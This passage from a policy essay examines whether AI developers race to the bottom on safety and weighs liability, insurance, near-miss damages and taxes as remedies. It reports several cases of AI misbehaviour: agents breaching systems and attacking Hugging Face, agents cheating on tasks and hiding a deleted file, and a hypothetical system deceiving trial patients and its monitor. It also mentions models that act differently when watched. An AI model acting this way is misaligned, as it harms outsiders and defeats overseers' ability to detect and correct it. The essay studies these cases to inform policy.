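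So competition doesn't always stop a leading developer from slowing down, even when a comparable model may appear every fortnight. But OpenAI paused after a disaster had begun to look possible, and that disaster would have hurt OpenAI too. Its agents had breached its own internal systems, and Hugging Face had gone to the police. A company concerned only with harm to itself might also have paused.

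Before July, OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. Supporters of the race view can argue that a company under less pressure would have monitored them all. But OpenAI may equally have underestimated its models, a mistake it could have made without competitors.

### A warning from two rivals

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and kept their methods secret. Both promised to move their own systems to safer cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned, and to strengthen the safeguards that stop their models from helping with attacks on cryptography. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, called the announcement a "rare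 joint statement".

The two companies shared the credit and gave up most of the publicity that either could have gained by publishing its finding first to show what its model could do. A company that cared only about beating its rival might have taken that publicity. But insecure cryptography would hurt them both, and neither lost ground by being cautious here. Neither promised to slow down. They wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs", and endorsed the argument that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. We would expect this kind of cooperation in a coordination problem, so it is weak evidence about whether companies would take precautions that let a rival pull ahead.

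Warnings can even speed up a race. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a developer that privately learns whether a hazard exists and how far its own research has come, then decides whether to publish evidence of the hazard. Because dangerous findings tend to accompany progress, a competitor can infer from a warning that the developer is further ahead than it seemed, and may invest more to catch up. A developer that foresees this has a reason to stay silent. Paying it to publish produces more warnings but may also prompt the competitor to invest more.

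Some evidence suggests that companies react this quickly. OpenAI began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The paper found no way to tell from public records whether an earlier disclosure by Anthropic had changed OpenAI's release schedule. The December statement makes this even harder to determine, because the companies also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries. Each company already had its own finding, so the joint warning probably spurred them less than a surprise disclosure by one would have spurred the other. But other developers learned from it that such discoveries were within reach.

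### From 0.8% to 62.8%

If competition pushed every developer towards the lowest standard, their models should behave about equally badly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, allows a rough check of this. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

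| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The worst rate is 78 times the best. Each figure is imprecise (Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%), but no plausible error could explain a gap that large. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of a race to the bottom, in which everyone ends up at the same low level of safety.

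Gray Swan's test results are much weaker evidence against the 2013 model. In that model, strong teams take more precautions than weak ones when each knows only its own capability. With five teams, full enmity and a maximum capability of 2, a team at the maximum chooses a safety level of 0.4 and a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses 0.1. The stronger team's level is four times as high, but still far below what it would choose alone. The developers with the best scores in Gray Swan's test also build some of the most capable models, so the ranking fits this version of the model about as well as it fits the optimists' view.

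Differences within companies are a problem for both. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, although they come from one company with one set of rivals. Something about the individual models, perhaps their size or training, must matter a great deal. The ranking also changes with the hazard. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

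Customers also dislike cheating, so a low rate may show only that the market rewards reliability. Cheating may still matter for larger dangers. Faisal reports Anthropic research in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to behave worse in more serious ways. But the test doesn't measure how much time or money a developer spent on safety, and one set of results can't show whether standards are rising or falling. The test also depends on detecting the cheating. The UK AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, and it treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

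A wide spread is not reassuring if a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe, just as one low dike could let the sea flood Hirshleifer's island.

### When governments competed over pollution

Economists and political scientists have looked for a race to the bottom in environmental rules for decades, with far more data than anyone has on AI. American states compete for factories, and polluting costs less in a state with lax rules. If this competition sets off a race to the bottom, environmental quality should have fallen after the Reagan administration gave states more responsibility for the environment in the early 1980s. John List and Shelby Gerking (2000) found no general decline.

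American states respond to each other's environmental policies. Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet (2002) found that strict neighbours led a state to raise its standards, while lax neighbours had little effect. David Konisky (2007) found that states responded to their economic competitors by both tightening and relaxing their enforcement of federal pollution laws. Neal Woods (2006) found something like a race to the bottom in the enforcement of surface-mining rules, where states that were stricter than their competitors tended to relax. Katharina Holzinger, Christoph Knill and Thomas Sommerer (2008) studied 24 countries between 1970 and 2000. They found that competition had little visible effect and that environmental rules grew stricter and more alike, mostly because of international agreements and the exchange of ideas.

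These results are a reason for caution about inferring a race to the bottom from incentives alone. They don't prove that competition was harmless, since rules can become stricter everywhere and still be weaker than they would have been without competition. Federal law also set minimums for many state standards, and residents who breathed the polluted air could vote against the governor. AI developers mostly don't face similar constraints.

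The results were worse where the victims lived elsewhere. Hilary Sigman (2005) found that water quality was about 4% lower downstream of states that had taken over enforcement of clean-water rules from the federal government. These states were letting some of their pollution flow to their neighbours. This is an externality rather than a race to the bottom, and it's the closer parallel to an AI developer whose risks fall mainly on strangers.

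### Data that would settle it

The most useful facts are simple ones that companies already have, such as how many days testers had with the final version of each model and what share of computing power went to safety work each month. STREAM gives a model report full credit only if it includes a rough figure for how long safety teams had to consider the results. Gan notes that monitoring how much computing power goes to safety doesn't reveal any capability findings, so a company could disclose its share without helping its rivals.

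Researchers could then compare these figures before and after a rival's release, but releases are so frequent that the weeks after one overlap with the weeks before the next. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* found only three periods in its data with no comparable release within two weeks. Rumours also make the starting date unclear, because a company may begin to hurry before its rival has announced anything.

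In *Race to the Bottom*, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein (2025) studied biologists who compete to be first to publish the structure of a protein. The most promising proteins attracted the most competition, and scientists finished those projects faster but at lower quality, by objective measures. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, a comparison that comes close to showing how the same work would have turned out without the race. *Racing to Release* (2026) applies the same framework to models shared on Hugging Face, but it measures quality by "likes", so it can't show how competition affects safety.

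A study of a frontier developer could compare models that face a new rival with models that don't. Suppose that after a competitor's release, testing time falls from 60 days to 40 for models sold to the same customers, and from 50 days to 45 for models the company uses only internally. Better automation could explain a five-day fall in both groups. The other 15 days would be a reasonable estimate of the rival's effect on safety testing, provided that testers also missed more problems in the shorter time.

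Internal models aren't a perfect comparison, because companies race to do research as well as to sell products. One of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. If rivalry also hurries the testing of such models, the 15 days would be an underestimate of its effect.

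## Can liability make developers bear the risk?

A company that cuts 15 days from its safety tests to match a rival saves money only if somebody else pays for the harm caused by flaws the testers miss. Liability would make the company pay for that harm, whatever its reason for hurrying, though a court can't collect more than the company owns.

### Negligence, strict liability and punitive damages

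Most American accident law is based on negligence. The victim has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. In practice, courts mostly compare the company with others in its industry. Under strict liability, the victim has to prove only that the company's activity caused the harm, and the company pays even if it took every reasonable precaution.

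Suppose releasing a model would earn a developer $30 million and benefit nobody else. Standard tests cost $5 million and leave a 2% chance of a $1 billion accident, which is $20 million of expected harm. A new safety method would cost another $8 million and halve the danger. The developer's expected profit is then:

| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tests | $25 million | $5 million |
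| Standard tests and the new method | $17 million | $7 million |

Under negligence, the developer runs only the standard tests and leaves others to bear the remaining risk, because courts are unlikely to demand a method that no other company uses. Under strict liability, it is better off paying for the new method. If the release would earn only $20 million, a strictly liable developer would lose money with or without the new method, so it would not release the model. Under negligence, it would release the model and make a $15 million profit.

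The strict-liability column also shows the result for society as a whole, which is why strict liability is the textbook answer to an externality. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) says it shifts risk from society to the companies. Weil adds that courts can apply it more easily because they need not decide what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical field. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate standard if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger that AI agents pose to third parties.

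Neither standard covers harm that a developer causes by speeding up the race. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies learn from it, and OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and releases something harmful. No court would plausibly make Meta pay for the harm.

Punitive damages are money awarded on top of compensation. Courts usually award them only for malice or recklessness, but economists also see them as a way to make up for harms the injurer doesn't pay for. If a polluter pays for only one spill in four, charging it four times the damage for that spill restores its reason to be careful.

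### Harm larger than the company

A developer worth $500 billion might release a model with a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion. Even under strict liability, the developer can lose only what it owns, so its expected bill is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. The other $45 billion is expected harm for which victims would not be compensated.

This developer would refuse to spend $20 billion on a safeguard that removed the danger. It would also gain nothing from a safeguard that reduced the harm from $5 trillion to $1 trillion, because either sum would bankrupt it. Such a company is judgment-proof, and the part of an award that it cannot pay does not deter it. If the catastrophe were extinction, no one would be left to sue, so the developer would expect to pay nothing.

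Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, uses two past disasters to show how much harm a $500 billion company could pay for. It could cover the estimated $125 billion of damage from Hurricane Katrina, but only about 3% of the estimated $16 trillion that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States.

Smaller companies in other industries already behave as this reasoning predicts. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, cites strong evidence of this from environmental accidents. The economist Judson Boomhower, whom Trout cites, for example, found that environmental outcomes improved after Texas made oil and gas producers post bonds against the damage they might leave behind.

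People might instead try to sue before a disaster. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* put that question to lawyers, who were doubtful.

### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes to collect earlier. Some accidents are small enough for a developer to pay for but show that it had been running a much larger risk. He would have courts add punitive damages in these cases to cover the catastrophe that did not happen. The calculation has four steps:

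1. A model causes ordinary harm, and the court awards the victims compensation.
2. The court estimates the catastrophic risk the developer took when it released the model. A one-in-a-million chance of a $100 trillion loss is $100 million of expected harm.
3. It estimates how likely the release was to produce a near miss that ended in court. Say the chance was 1%.
4. It divides the first figure by the second. The punitive damages are $100 million ÷ 0.01, or $10 billion.

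Before the release, the developer faces a 1% chance of paying $10 billion, or an expected cost of $100 million. That equals the expected harm, so it has a reason to prevent the catastrophe even though no court could make the developer pay for one.

Weil gives the example of an AI system that recruits patients for a risky drug trial by deceiving them, and hides this from both its users and the AI that monitors it. A hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each. The court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, or $2 billion of expected harm, and awards each patient another $20 million. The example doesn't divide the $2 billion by the chance that the deception would come to light. If that chance was only 10%, the developer's expected bill was $200 million, and the court should have awarded $20 billion in total.

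Dividing by a small probability can make the damages more than the developer can pay, which brings back the judgment-proof problem. The table gives the damages needed to charge for two risks: the $100 million in the four steps and the $45 billion that the $500 billion developer would leave unpaid.

| Chance of a near miss | Damages for $100 million of risk | Damages for $45 billion of risk |
|---|---|---|
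| 10% | $1 billion | $450 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion | $4.5 trillion |
| 0.01% | $1 trillion | $450 trillion |

The developer can pay only the first two sums in the middle column and only the first sum in the last column. If the chance of a near miss is 1%, a court could make it pay for at most $5 billion of risk. Weil's method therefore works well for small risks of enormous harm, but it works for larger risks only if near misses are common.

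### Rare, hidden or hard to measure

Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if developers expect few warnings, though he sees no strong reason to think that likely. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 supports his view, since it did limited harm but revealed a larger danger. But more capable systems might make fewer visible mistakes before a large one, especially if they can tell when people are watching. There is also no one to sue over a near miss if engineers catch the dangerous model before it hurts any outsider.

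Developers could also make near misses rarer without making catastrophe less likely. Suppose a company trains its model to avoid embarrassing small failures, and the chance of a near miss falls from 1% to 0.1%. If courts still award $10 billion, the company's expected bill drops from $100 million to $10 million, while the chance of catastrophe stays the same. A court that knew about the change would raise the award to $100 billion, but it would have to learn about the change from the company. Courts could partly fix this by awarding the extra damages only where the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also have made the large one less likely.

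A $10 billion award gives companies a strong reason to hide what they find. Trout cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which found that cyber insurers hired lawyers who concealed damaging information. Hiding information may be harder for AI companies. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect countless court fights over AI, with "a historic paper trail to tap". But employees may write less down after the first large award.

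The jury would also have to estimate two small probabilities. If its estimate of the catastrophic risk is ten times too high and its estimate of the near-miss chance is ten times too low, the award will be a hundred times too large. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may treat unexpected AI behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of its size, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed, while a regulator has to guess in advance. That is true, but a regulator can often require a cheap test without deciding whether the risk is one in a million or one in ten thousand. A jury would have to decide, and its award would be $10 billion at the lower risk and $1 trillion at the higher.

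Each side in court could find an eminent expert to support its case. According to Friedman, Amodei has put the risk of an AI-caused extinction-level event at 10% to 25%, and Hinton, who once gave a similar figure, now puts it above 50%. Other researchers consider the danger negligible.

Disagreement matters even before a trial, because liability deters a developer only as much as the developer expects to pay. It therefore has the least effect on the most optimistic developers, who most need restraining. For example, a developer that puts the chance of a near miss at 0.01% instead of 1% will calculate its expected bill as $1 million, when the court intended $100 million.

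American courts would also have to change their rules. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards would be constitutional if their ratio to compensation exceeded single digits. The ratio in the drug-trial example is 200 to 1. Weil points to some precedents for high ratios, and would prefer legislation to waiting for judges so that developers know the rules in advance. A legislature could drop the requirement of malice but could not override a constitutional limit on the ratio.

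### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman proposes shared residual liability, under which all the other frontier developers would cover any damages that the responsible company could not pay. He models it on the American funds that require insurers to pay the customers of a failed insurer. A formula would set each developer's share according to how risky it was, and might include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

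Suppose five developers are each worth $500 billion and equally risky, and there is a 1% chance that one of them does $5 trillion of harm. Together they could pay $2.5 trillion, so the industry's expected bill rises from $5 billion to $25 billion, half the expected harm. The $20 billion safeguard that a single developer refused to buy would now be worth $5 billion to each of the five. They could split the cost at $4 billion each, and each would be $1 billion better off.

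The risky developer's own incentive has not changed, since it can still lose at most $500 billion. Any improvement has to come from its rivals, who now have a reason to inspect it and press it to be careful. Friedman thinks they would share safety tools, agree on common practices and set up joint insurance, as many large American law firms have done. But each rival would prefer the other three to do the inspecting. The rivals might also use safety as an excuse to keep a newcomer out, which is a reason to be wary of the antitrust exemption Friedman suggests.

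Pooling the bill could make a developer less careful if it expected others to pay. Friedman's simplest safeguard is to charge the others only after the responsible company has spent everything it has. He worries that this could destroy a company close to a safety breakthrough, so he also considers starting the shared payments earlier and treating them as loans to the company.

A more serious weakness of his formula is that it uses computing power, model size and revenue, which measure how big a developer is but are a poor guide to how careful it is. A company that doubled its testing would owe the same share as before. A government also seems unlikely to let five of its most valuable companies fail at once, and liability would deter a developer less if it expected a rescue.

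### What an insurer would have to do

Insurance can make a developer pay for risk before anything goes wrong. Weil would require coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could release a model only if it bought a policy or persuaded its investors to set aside enough money of their own. The requirement is his answer to developers who are optimistic about the risk, because the insurer loses money if they are wrong.

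But insured people sometimes take less care, since someone else will pay. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's prices, inspections and conditions outweigh this effect, and the evidence he collects is mixed. American drivers who let their insurers monitor them became 30% safer. Insurance against large spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced them, but insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to have made it worse.

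He then contrasts two ways to make insurance compulsory for AI:

| | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy it | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| What it covers | Many kinds of harm, mostly small, with exclusions | Named catastrophic risks, with no exclusions |
| Amount | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including one the developer owns | A financially strong insurer that the developer does not own |

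Under the weak version, insurers would sell cheap policies and wait to see what went wrong. The largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries, which would have no incentive to restrain them. Under the strong version, a single claim could cost an insurer so much that it would have to study the danger before selling a policy, and it would have only a few companies to inspect. Trout also wants strict liability, because an insurer under a negligence rule can save money by helping its clients look careful.

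No such insurance market exists yet. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure. Insurers told him they might cover a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the amount covered, or $18 million to $30 million for a $300 million policy, but he expects them to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. He therefore proposes that governments encourage developers to set up an insurer they own jointly, and threaten to force the insurance industry into a pool if the developers don't.

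Even the strong version would barely reduce the judgment-proof problem, since $2 billion is 0.04% of $5 trillion. Its value would come from giving a well-informed outsider a financial stake. But insurers are better at pricing dangers they have thought of than ones they have not. Before September 2001, they typically covered terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion.

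### The nuclear precedent

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. In the 1950s, American utilities were unwilling to build reactors without insurance, which insurers would not provide. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 resolved this deadlock. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the act made reactor operators strictly liable, combined private insurance with a government backstop, and capped the industry's liability.

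The insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for the worse ones. A 1981 study inferred from the insurers' prices that they expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers closer to the truth, according to Trout. This is the best evidence that insurers can judge a rare technological danger better than officials can. It is weaker evidence that they made the plants safer, because government inspectors were visiting the same plants.

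The nuclear system also has something like shared residual liability. Since 1975, every reactor operator in the country has had to contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. The total is now roughly $16 billion, and the law does not require operators to pay more.

Weil thinks this cap would be a mistake for AI. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so the law can limit what operators owe and rely on safety rules. Regulators don't yet know how to make the most capable AI safe, so he wants developers to bear the largest risks and look for ways to reduce them. Trout objects less to a cap if it is high enough, because he doubts that a company would take much more care to avoid a $50 billion bill than a $20 billion one (both figures are illustrative). They disagree about how much more developers could learn about making AI safe if they faced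 greater liability.

AI would also be harder to insure than a nuclear reactor. A reactor stays in one place and its failures are easy to recognise, whereas *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident.

### What American law provides now

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic AI risk. The laws require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires an independent audit. None of them makes a developer pay the victims of a catastrophe.

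California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the California Legislature, it penalizes only failures such as not publishing a required document, making a false statement or breaking the company's own safety plan, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state's attorney general enforces the law. Whistleblowers can sue to protect themselves, but they can win only court orders and lawyers' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025).

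New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. Legislators wrote in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* that collective safety depends partly on developers taking care in proportion to foreseeable risks. But Section 1427 gives private citizens no right to sue over violations, so victims cannot claim damages under the Act when a developer fails to take that care.

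The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* has the same penalties and also rules out private suits over violations. But it leaves existing rights and remedies in place, so victims can still bring an ordinary negligence case. They could also ask a court to treat frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, which would make the developer strictly liable.

A $1 million penalty is one twenty-thousandth of what a developer could gain if releasing a model early would earn it $20 billion. The duties to publish a safety plan and report incidents may matter more than the fines. A victim's lawyer can try to hold the company to the promises in its plan, and an incident report can reveal a near miss that the company would rather have kept quiet. Any system of charging for near misses would need records like these.

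Congress may go further. In autumn 2026, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, as Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported. Until a legislature or a court adopts a stricter rule, most victims will have to prove negligence, and courts will judge a developer largely by what its rivals do. If competition leads all developers to drop the same precaution, each can cite the others' conduct in its defence.

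## Can AI risk be taxed as carbon is?

Under a tax, the government would charge each developer for the danger it creates, before anyone is hurt and regardless of what its rivals do. Nobody would have to prove in court that the developer had been careless. Dozens of governments already price carbon emissions, so climate policy is the obvious place to look for a model.

### How far AI risk resembles climate change

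A power company that burns coal keeps the profit and bears almost none of the harm from warming, much as an AI developer keeps the gains from a risky release. Both problems also involve free riding. In The New York Review of Books, the economist William Nordhaus quotes Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman, who note that the benefits of cutting emissions are spread thinly across seven billion other people. Governments can free ride too, because international law does not force any country to join a treaty.

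The worst outcomes of both climate change and AI are unlikely but would do enormous harm. Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, modelled a world in which warming does little harm up to three degrees but ruins the economy not far above that. With no climate policy before 2060, there was a 5% chance of losing more than half of the world's output by 2100. Later generations would suffer much of the harm, as they would after an AI catastrophe.

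AI risk is therefore an externality on the same global scale as climate change. Whether a tax can correct it depends mainly on what a tax office can measure. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) compares catastrophic AI risk with environmental risk, but only "in some narrow ways": either could do irreversible harm.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, and a government can work out a power station's emissions from the fuel it burns. The nearest equivalent for AI is a training run, measured by the number of calculations it takes. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI taxes, notes that the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order both used this number as a stand-in for capability and risk. But two runs of the same size can pose very different risks, for instance if only one developer excludes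 virology papers from the training data. Algorithms also improve, so the same number of calculations produces a more capable model each year. Faivre and Cen call size thresholds brittle because companies can restructure their work to stay below them. It is also unclear whether a company that adapts somebody else's model should count as a developer.

Carbon emissions come from so many cars, boilers and factories that no government knows what it would cost each owner to cut them. A carbon tax therefore sets one price and lets the owners decide how much to cut. Only a few companies build frontier models, and officials could examine every one of them, so a single price is much less useful for AI risk.

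Warming also builds up over decades. If a carbon tax is too low, the government can raise it, and the emissions in the meantime will have done only a small part of the total damage. A single AI model might do all its damage at once, before the government could raise the tax on it.

Finally, AI risk may come mostly from whichever developer reaches a dangerous ability first, whereas the harm from coal is roughly proportional to the amount burned. Suppose five developers train models of the same size. The leader's release adds 0.1 percentage points to the probability of a $100 trillion catastrophe, which is $100 billion of expected harm. After that, each of the other four releases adds only 0.01 points, or $10 billion. A tax on computing power set to raise $140 billion, the total expected harm, would charge each developer $28 billion. A leader that stood to gain $50 billion would pay the tax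 and go ahead, although the expected harm was twice its gain. The same tax would deter a follower that stood to gain $20 billion, although its model would add only $10 billion of expected harm.

A higher tax rate for the leading developer would fix this. It would also shrink the reward for being first, which drove much of the speed in Gan's model of the race. But officials would have to know how dangerous the leading model was before its release, and they could not judge that from its size.

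### Setting the rate

A Pigouvian tax on an AI release equals the amount by which the release raises the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the loss. The table is based on an assumed loss of $100 trillion and the developer from the earlier example, which is worth $500 billion and would gain $20 billion from an early release.

| Added probability | Tax | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
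| 0.001% | $1 billion | Pays and releases |
| 0.01% | $10 billion | Pays and releases |
| 0.1% | $100 billion | Holds the model back |
| 1% | $1 trillion | Could not pay |

The decision changes at a risk of 0.02%, but no test can reliably distinguish a 0.01% risk from a 0.1% risk when the event has never happened. Faivre and Cen call such estimates "inherently speculative".

Other environmental taxes are hard to set too. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, observed that a tax equal to the damage "has rarely proved feasible". They proposed that governments instead choose an acceptable level of pollution and adjust the tax until polluters reach it. But the likely mistakes are smaller for carbon. In Pizer's model, replacing gradual damage with a cliff at three degrees raised the best tax for 2010 from about $8 to $35 per ton of carbon.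 Moving from a 0.01% risk to a 1% risk multiplies the AI tax by 100. (The two carbon taxes drifted much further apart by 2060, to $30 and more than $500, but a real government would have had 50 years to find out which was right.)

### Before release or after the harm

A government could collect the tax at either of two times, and Guerreiro and colleagues analyze the problems with each. In their model, a single developer chooses how advanced a system to build, can test it on a few users, and then decides whether to release it to everyone.

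A tax charged after the harm equals the actual damage, so the government doesn't have to forecast it. If the developer can pay in full and agrees with the government about the danger, it makes the same choices as a planner who cares about everyone. As with liability, this fails when the developer cannot pay in full. Guerreiro and colleagues cap the tax at the developer's revenue. If that is $30 billion, a developer that runs a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion of harm expects to pay only $0.3 billion, while the expected harm is $50 billion.

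A tax before release equals the expected harm, here $50 billion. The developer cannot pay this either, but the tax still stops it from releasing the system, because it would hand over all $30 billion it earned and still face its own share of the danger. The planner wouldn't release the system either. If the expected harm were $20 billion, the developer could pay the whole tax. The main attraction of taxing in advance is that a company may well be able to pay a tax on a small chance of catastrophe even if it could never pay for the catastrophe itself.

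Even without a cap, a tax charged after harm does little to restrain an optimistic developer, because the developer expects the bill to be small. The same is true of liability. The government could add a surcharge for optimism, but nobody can see what the developer really believes, so the developer could avoid the surcharge by pretending to be pessimistic.

Guerreiro and colleagues think false pessimism would also undermine a tax before release. But their own formula suggests that the danger is slight, because the government's estimate sets the charge for harm to everyone except the developer. That leaves only harm to the developer itself to disagree about, and with 100 million households, the surcharge would be at most one hundred-millionth of the tax.

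Optimism does more damage earlier, when the developer decides what to build. An optimistic developer expects the tests to go well and the later tax to be low, so it may build something riskier than the government would want. A tax at release cannot fix this, even with the surcharge. Governments would also find it hard to enforce multibillion-dollar taxes on harm that, in most cases, never happened.

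Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that these taxes are "too complex to implement in practice". They propose instead that a regulator require tests and approve each release, as with new drugs. The regulator then doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs or wealth. Testing can also justify building a more innovative system. In one numerical example, an unregulated developer builds a system at level 0.6 on the model's scale of innovation and releases it immediately. A planner who had to release without testing would choose 0.16, but one who could test first would choose 10.7. That system has only a 10% chance of doing no harm to outsiders, but the planner can discard it if the test goes badly.

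This result depends on tests being nearly harmless. In the model, harm grows with the number of users, so a trial on a few people does almost no harm. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test. For systems that might escape, a regulator would have to step in before the developer built them. Approval at release also comes too late to deter developers from building systems that are too ambitious. The regulator could threaten to reject such a system, but once it had been built and passed its tests, approving it would do more good than banning it. Developers can foresee this and build it anyway.

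### A price or a limit?

*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman 1974) gave economists their standard rule for choosing between a tax and a limit. The two would work equally well if a government knew everything, but they differ when it doesn't know how much it will cost companies to cut back. With a tax, the government sets the price of each unit but can't be sure how much companies will cut, whereas a limit fixes the size of the cut and leaves its cost uncertain.

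Suppose the government's best estimate is that developers should cut their frontier training by 10 units. It expects the tenth unit to cost them $10 billion, and each unit to cost $1 billion more than the one before. Costs are equally likely to turn out $4 billion a unit higher or $4 billion a unit lower than expected. Under a tax of $10 billion a unit, developers cut 6 units if costs are high and 14 if they are low, whereas under a limit they cut 10 in either case.

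The better choice depends on how quickly the benefit of another unit falls as the cuts get larger. Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of a tax is

σ²(c − d) / 2c².

Here *c* is the slope of the cost curve ($1 billion per unit in the example), *d* is the slope of the benefit curve, which shows the harm that each further unit of cuts prevents, and σ² is the variance of the cost (16 in the example).

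| Slope of the benefit curve, *d* | Better choice | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| $0.25 billion per unit | Tax | $6 billion |
| $1 billion per unit | Neither | None |
| $2 billion per unit | Limit | $8 billion |

When the curve is flat, every unit prevents about the same harm, so it is best to cut more when cutting is cheap. When it is steep, falling four units short does far more harm than the saving is worth. In Weitzman's example, an emergency rescue needs a certain number of flights, and offering a price for each one might bring too few, which would be a disaster.

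For carbon, the curve is nearly flat, because one year's emissions add little to what is already in the air. Weitzman wrote in a later paper that the theory "strongly advises a fixed price" for this reason. Karp and Traeger quote him in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, then re-examine that advice. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, found that a price on greenhouse gases would bring several times the net benefit of a limit. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*, traces economists' preference for carbon taxes over permits to Weitzman's theorem. In 2019, more than 45 leading economists, 28 of them Nobel laureates, signed a petition for a carbon tax.

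If there is a level of AI capability beyond which people lose control, the curve is steep and the same rule favours a limit. Weitzman also shows that limits do better when cutting back is most expensive at the times it is most useful. This is likely with AI, because the training runs a company would least like to give up are the ones that produce the most capable and potentially most dangerous models. Under a tax, developers would cut back least on those runs.

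The small number of developers also weakens the case for a tax. One advantage of a tax is that the companies with the lowest costs make the largest cuts. With *n* companies whose costs are independent, the formula uses *d*/*n* in place of *d*. For 10,000 independent factories, a tax is therefore better than a limit unless the benefit curve is at least 10,000 times as steep as the cost curve, but for five developers that threshold falls to five times. AI developers also use similar chips and methods, so their costs probably rise and fall together. If they do so perfectly, the original formula applies regardless of the number of companies.

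Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School object that this case for limits holds only if the government must charge a fixed rate. They would let the tax follow the harm, with a low tax for safe amounts and a very high one beyond the danger point. In principle this is better than a limit. With AI, though, the tax beyond the danger point would be more than any developer could pay, so it would amount to a ban. The government would also still have to know where the danger point was.

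Pizer's results also weaken the case for limits, even when everyone knows where the cliff is. In his most extreme comparison, the best tax and the best limit each brought gains of more than $34 trillion, and the limit was better by about $600 billion. The limit's advantage over the tax was never more than 10% in any of his cases. One reason is that a limit on emissions does not fix the temperature, so a cautious government has to cut too much under either policy. A cap on computing power has the same weakness, because nobody knows how much computing power makes a model dangerous. If nobody knows where the cliff is, expected damage rises gradually, which further weakens the case for a limit.

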